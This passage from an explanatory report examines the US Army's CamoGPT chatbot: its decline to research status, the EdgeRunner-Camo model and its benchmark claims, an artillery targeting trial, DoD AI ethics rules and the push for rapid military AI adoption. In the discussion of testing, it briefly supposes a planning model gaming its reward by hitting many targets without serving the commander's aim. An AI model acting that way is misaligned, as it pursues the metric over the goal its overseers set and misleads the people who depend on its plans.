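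The Army was encouraging wider use before anyone had solved this problem. In March 2025 the Center for Army Lessons Learned published *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), which gives guidance on using CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, the Air Force's equivalent, in military planning and describes the tools' limits. An artillery brigade tried CamoGPT in its work, and Army staff used it to screen training materials.

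CamoGPT was officially an experiment throughout this period. Tradewind AI lists it at technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which the Pentagon normally assigns to technology that works in a laboratory. Its authorisation on the unclassified network covers research, development, experimentation and related support. Having tens of thousands of users is unusual for a laboratory prototype and suggests that the Army badly needed a chatbot it could use at work.

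### Why it went back to being a research tool

The Army met that need by buying a service. In May 2025 it launched the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on software from the company Ask Sage. The workspace offers commercial models from OpenAI and Google alongside open ones. The contract allows the Army to spend up to $49 million over a five-year ordering period, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). Users got 30 days free. After that, their organisations had to supply tokens, the units in which the Army pays for use.

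Army staff prompted the Workspace to write its own launch announcement. The announcement's main example is that the Army updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, a job that would have taken one person 50,000 hours. The announcement converts this to 5.7 years, which assumes working around the clock; at normal full-time hours, it would be closer to 25 years. The Army did not say how many of the new descriptions were correct.

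Fortune (2026) reported that GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, had 1.7 million users by September 2026 and was adding ChatGPT and Grok. That is more than 20 times as many users as CamoGPT had a year earlier. CamoGPT, with eight people hosting free models, could hardly compete with it on model quality or user support.

The Army says CamoGPT returned to research when the Workspace arrived, but Doyle's team was still trying to make the chatbot a program of record three months later, so the change cannot have been very abrupt. By January 2026 the Army was describing CamoGPT as a place to try out ideas for use elsewhere, which makes permanent funding for the chatbot itself look unlikely.

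The Air Force announced plans to phase out NIPRGPT, and the Marine Corps was also moving away from its older tools, while the Coast Guard kept improving its own chatbot. The Army kept CamoGPT mainly to test agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task in several steps and use other software along the way. An agent might search a unit's files, fill in a spreadsheet and draft a report from it. CamoGPT already lets users connect the model to their own tools. The Army plans to move what works into systems for headquarters and for troops in the field, but it has not named any agent it has moved.

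### EdgeRunner-Camo

CamoGPT's developers could not train the Army-specific model that Doyle wanted, but a company did so a year later. On 18 August 2026, the center and a startup, EdgeRunner AI, announced EdgeRunner-Camo, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The model is open-weight, so users can run a copy on their own computers. EdgeRunner made it by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on specialised material. That material included data from CamoGPT, so the chatbot's users helped to produce the new model.

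The partners analysed 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages. These figures come from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), which relayed a report in The Defense Post. They deserve some caution because the article also mistakes CamoGPT for an older EdgeRunner model. The partners removed personal information, questions unrelated to the military, and questions that the model could answer only by looking something up or using another tool.

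That last filter makes sense for a model that has to work alone, but it also means the training favoured answering from memory. When doctrine changes, the model's memory will be out of date until someone retrains it. A current manual would still be the safer source for the lieutenant's question about screens and guards.

EdgeRunner-Camo runs offline because soldiers may have no connection. *EDGERUNNER 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an earlier model from the same company, explains that an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the network leading to it. Security rules also keep classified information off public networks, even in peacetime. Running the model locally also means the Army does not pay a cloud provider for each use.

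EdgeRunner says the new model reduces error rates by up to 37 percent on six new Army benchmarks, which the company created with the center. The 37 percent figure is the best of the six results. It comes from the company's announcement, which does not identify the model used for comparison and leaves the methods and detailed results to a separate joint report. The practical value depends on the original error rate, since a 37 percent reduction could take a model from 40 wrong answers in 100 to about 25, or from 10 to about 6.

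The company's earlier paper helps in judging what such a figure might mean. FitzGerald and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records. One language model summarised military documents, another wrote questions and answers from them, and a third corrected or rejected the poor ones. They compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then one of the best available, on four military tests with three settings for reasoning length. Another AI model graded the answers.

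EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven were statistical ties. That is impressive for a model small enough to run on a good laptop. It was weakest on combat medicine, where it lost to GPT-5 at the highest reasoning setting, even though medics cut off from the network are among the people an offline model is supposed to help.

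Some of the ties involved large differences. On a cyber operations test of 142 questions, EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, but this counted as a tie because the test was so small. On a general military test of 5,000 questions, a difference of about 5 percent was enough to count as a win. A 37 percent improvement could therefore be real or mostly luck, depending on how many questions the Army benchmark contains. EdgeRunner kept the earlier tests secret for national security reasons but invited US service members and civil servants to ask for an audit.

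## How reliable are its systems, and what is its part in the dispute over responsible military AI?

The best public evidence on how CamoGPT performs for soldiers comes from a five-day trial in May 2025, run by the 41st Field Artillery Brigade and its parent headquarters, V Corps. The brigade, stationed at Grafenwoehr in Germany, used the chatbot to help plan artillery strikes during an exercise called Swift Response 25.

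### The artillery brigade's trial

In *AI in Corps Targeting*, Maxwell, Roger and Davis describe a trial in which human planners and CamoGPT each produced courses of action for the same targeting problem. A course of action is a staff's proposed plan for a mission, which the commander usually compares with alternatives. The trial covered only lethal ground-to-ground strikes.

Planners gave CamoGPT much of the information a staff would normally use, as plain text and structured documents: the enemy's likely positions, a list of the targets most worth hitting, reconnaissance coverage, ammunition forecasts and the planned movements of friendly units. In under five minutes, CamoGPT produced several plans that ranked the targets, sequenced the strikes, identified the reconnaissance the strikes required and forecast resupply needs.

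The plans also exposed problems that a tired staff might have missed, such as gaps in reconnaissance and strikes in an illogical order. The human planners were better at coordinating strikes with the movement of other units, deceiving the enemy and judging context. CamoGPT performed poorly on badly organised inputs. It could not analyse terrain or interpret the commander's intent, the short statement of what a commander wants an operation to achieve.

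Five minutes is very fast, but it seems to cover only the drafting. Someone first had to work out where the enemy probably was and which targets mattered, which can take a staff much longer than writing the plan. Maxwell and colleagues compare the two sets of plans in a chart, but their text doesn't include the humans' planning time or any quality scores. They also don't explain in the text who judged CamoGPT's plans "viable", or how many of the gaps it flagged were real. Checking any false gaps would take up some of the time the staff had saved.

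Maxwell commanded the brigade, so he knew the work well but also had an interest in its success. One brigade's experience over five days is decent evidence that CamoGPT can give a staff a useful first draft, but it cannot establish how often the draft would be dangerously wrong.

Maxwell and colleagues nevertheless call AI-informed targeting "an operational reality". But Army artillery leaders said that autumn that the technology was nowhere near what it needed to be, according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025).

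The brigade planned a second phase for October 2025, during V Corps' Avenger Triad exercise. It wanted to add electronic warfare and space capabilities, connect CamoGPT to the Army's fire-control software and let several planners edit a plan together. It was relying on the center for much of this engineering. Blanco (2026) reported in *AI on the Frontline* that the brigade used an AI system to speed up targeting at another V Corps exercise in March 2026. It is unclear whether that system was CamoGPT.

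### What the Army tells users

The Army's guidance for CamoGPT users mixes caution with some very ambitious suggestions. Pharathikoune recommends training, exercises and continuous evaluation. But one sample prompt asks for the best way to allocate a whole division's ammunition and for a list of high-value targets. Another asks for an analysis of social media in a region for signs that an adversary is planning an operation.

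Without internet access, CamoGPT could do the second task only with posts that the user had uploaded. A beginner who copied the prompt as printed might have received a fluent answer unsupported by evidence.

In August 2025, five months after that guidance appeared, Comanse described accurate answers to high-stakes questions as a goal for CamoGPT. The artillery brigade had already tried the chatbot on one of the highest-stakes questions, which targets to strike. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that people must check and refine the output every time, which is sensible but only works if those people can find the mistakes.

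### What a stronger test would look for

Other units have reported weaknesses that a test of CamoGPT should examine. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that has brought AI into all its staff sections. He said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and are therefore bad at developing courses of action.

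Bell's complaint about language models in general closely matches what the artillery brigade found about terrain. A plan can read well and still put launchers in a marsh, or send ammunition trucks over a bridge too weak for them. Testers could check every position and route against a map and count the impossible ones.

Another brigade staff, writing for the Modern War Institute, had more success with AI when it did not rely on the technology to devise the plan. The staff used AI to keep its sections' many documents consistent, because a change to one can make several others wrong. Its executive officer also used an AI tool to write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. AI "took a back seat" when the staff developed courses of action.

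This fits the artillery trial fairly well, since CamoGPT may have been most useful there for exposing gaps. A good test would therefore score drafting, cross-checking and questioning separately, because a single overall score could hide the fact that a tool produces excellent questions but poor plans.

*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* examines COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's planning tool, and warns against relying too heavily on numbers. It cites the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used the "body count" of enemy dead as a measure of progress. A planning model rewarded for destroying targets could similarly produce plans that hit many of them without helping the commander win.

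The same article raises the risk of overfitting, in which a model does well on situations like those in its training and badly on new ones. Testers could check for this by changing the weather, the enemy's equipment or the ammunition supply and seeing whether the plans still made sense. The article also warns that users often cannot see how a model reached its answer. For CamoGPT, reviewers could try to trace each recommendation to a document the staff supplied.

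Finally, someone should test the human reviewers. Testers could put 20 errors into a CamoGPT plan and give officers half an hour to find them. Even if the rules require human review, it would be a strong safeguard only if the officers found nearly all the errors, say 19, and a weak one if they found eight.

### A dispute over purpose

A reliable system can still be controversial because of what people use it for. In 2025 Army staff used CamoGPT to look for diversity-related content in training materials, while the Pentagon was removing such content from its websites. Language models suit this kind of search because they can go through far more text than a person and recognise a subject even when the wording varies. People who think the Army should keep the material would object to this use even if the search were completely accurate.

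Accuracy still matters, because a mistaken match could lead someone to delete material that nobody meant to remove. In the Pentagon's wider purge, officials flagged more than 26,000 images for removal, including some of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, according to Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*. The *Enola Gay* images were probably flagged because the aircraft's name contains the word "gay".

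The Pentagon later restored some of the pages it had taken down, including one about Jackie Robinson, the baseball player and Army veteran, according to MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025). These mistakes involved photographs and websites, so they aren't evidence against CamoGPT, but they show why a person should check each match before deleting anything.

### The ethical principles and Directive 3000.09

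The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and they apply to the center as they do to the rest of the department. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) repeats them. In plain terms:

- **Responsible:** people use judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** developers take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
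- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and developers test it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

CamoGPT fits the fourth principle awkwardly because a general chatbot has no single well-defined use. It can summarise a leave policy and rank targets for a missile strike. Good results on the first task are almost no evidence of how well it would do the second, so the Army would have to test each important use separately.

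The principles also offer little guidance on the training-materials dispute, because they mostly cover how people build and control a system and leave the choice of task to the chain of command.

Directive 3000.09 is stricter but covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. According to the Department of Defense's summary, designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions and be consistent with the ethical principles.

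The directive probably does not cover CamoGPT, because a chatbot that drafts a strike plan for officers to consider is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The center's early work on recognising targets for combat vehicles and long-range missiles comes closer to being covered, because a weapon could use that software directly. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. Under that approach, planning software might need the same proof of reliability as a missile.

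On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. The standing of the ethical principles is also less secure than it was, partly because the directive that requires weapons to follow them is under revision.

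The center's own contribution to ethics and testing is hard to determine. It hosted the philosopher David Barnes in 2019, and in 2024 it called for research on ways to evaluate complex systems and measure their compliance with ethical rules. It also helped create the six benchmarks for EdgeRunner-Camo. This work is relevant, but none of it provides an error rate for CamoGPT.

### The argument over speed

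Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made rapid AI adoption the Pentagon's official priority in January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes three coordinated memos on 9 January and a speech by Hegseth on 12 January. The Department of War (2026) headed its strategy memo "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

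In the speech, at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth said that "speed wins" and named test and evaluation among the barriers to be cleared, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that a new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it. Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles are Pentagon policy rather than law, so in theory the board could waive them too.

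The case for adopting military AI quickly is stronger than its slogans suggest. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, thinks the department has historically underused AI. An army can lose soldiers when its enemy plans faster, and software tests don't measure those deaths. Delay also creates risks in the office, where soldiers who lack an approved chatbot may turn to a public one.

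Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports that an Army corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and targeting, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Improvements in sensors and communications since then presumably account for some of the reduction. The figure measures a team's output rather than its accuracy, and the smaller team has far fewer people to notice a bad target.

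Admiral Brad Cooper responds, in a post that CSET quotes, that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But AI can change what that decision involves. An officer who receives a target list in seconds, instead of spending a day building it, has to trust the list or work out why each target is on it. Annett and Giordano likewise think the push for rapid adoption reconfigures decision-making authority.

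Critics of the policy worry most about the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The debate was already prominent in Washington when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, ahead of the September deadline.

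The critics' best argument is that nobody can weigh the danger of delay against the danger of error without measuring the errors. The Department of War counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil in the platform's first six months. It reported that many tasks that once took months now took days, but this does not show how many were done correctly.

Supporters of the policy can reply that laboratory tests miss problems that soldiers find within a week. The artillery trial partly supports this, because officers learned about CamoGPT's trouble with terrain by trying to plan with it. But they were on an exercise, with human planners working on the same problem. The trial is a good reason to give soldiers prototypes early, but a much weaker reason to rely on them in combat before anyone has measured how often they fail.

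### Who sets the limits on use

The January policy also requires companies to accept that the Pentagon may put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Today calls unprecedented. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

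The Pentagon's position has some merit, because elected governments make the law and a commander would not want a supplier to veto a legal mission. But there is little law on military AI, and the Pentagon can rewrite many of its own restrictions, so a supplier's terms can prohibit uses that no statute prohibits.

This dispute matters less for CamoGPT than for a commercial service. CamoGPT's open models and EdgeRunner-Camo both run on the Army's own machines, so their makers cannot monitor how soldiers use them or cut off access. That protects the Army from losing a tool during an operation, but it also leaves the Army almost entirely responsible for preventing misuse.

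### Matty at the Pentagon's AI office

Douglas Matty, the center's former director, later ran the Pentagon's AI office during part of this shift. DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* (2025) credits him with founding the center and leading it from 2020 to 2022. This slightly overstates his role in founding it, since he was Easley's deputy when the task force began. He was due to become the first permanent Chief Digital and AI Officer of Trump's second term on 21 April 2025.

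He left in December, after about eight months, to work on Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Many senior leaders and technical staff also left the office that year. In August the Pentagon put the office under Michael, who later said good people had left because it "wasn't moving to capability".

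GenAI.mil, which has since overshadowed CamoGPT, opened the week before news of Matty's departure. Matty ran the AI office while the Pentagon was preparing GenAI.mil, but it is unclear how much of the work was his or whether he favoured more testing or less. His career links the center to the Pentagon's AI leadership, but it is poor evidence that the center shaped the policy Hegseth announced a month after Matty left.

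Cameron Stanley took over the CDAO in January 2026. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying in the announcement, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." The renaming did not change any regulations or reflect a technical advance.

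The office's new website removed some useful information, naming only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Savan Kong, the Pentagon's former chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganising was normal but that the leadership of a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Soldiers who find a fault in a targeting system need to know who is responsible for fixing it.
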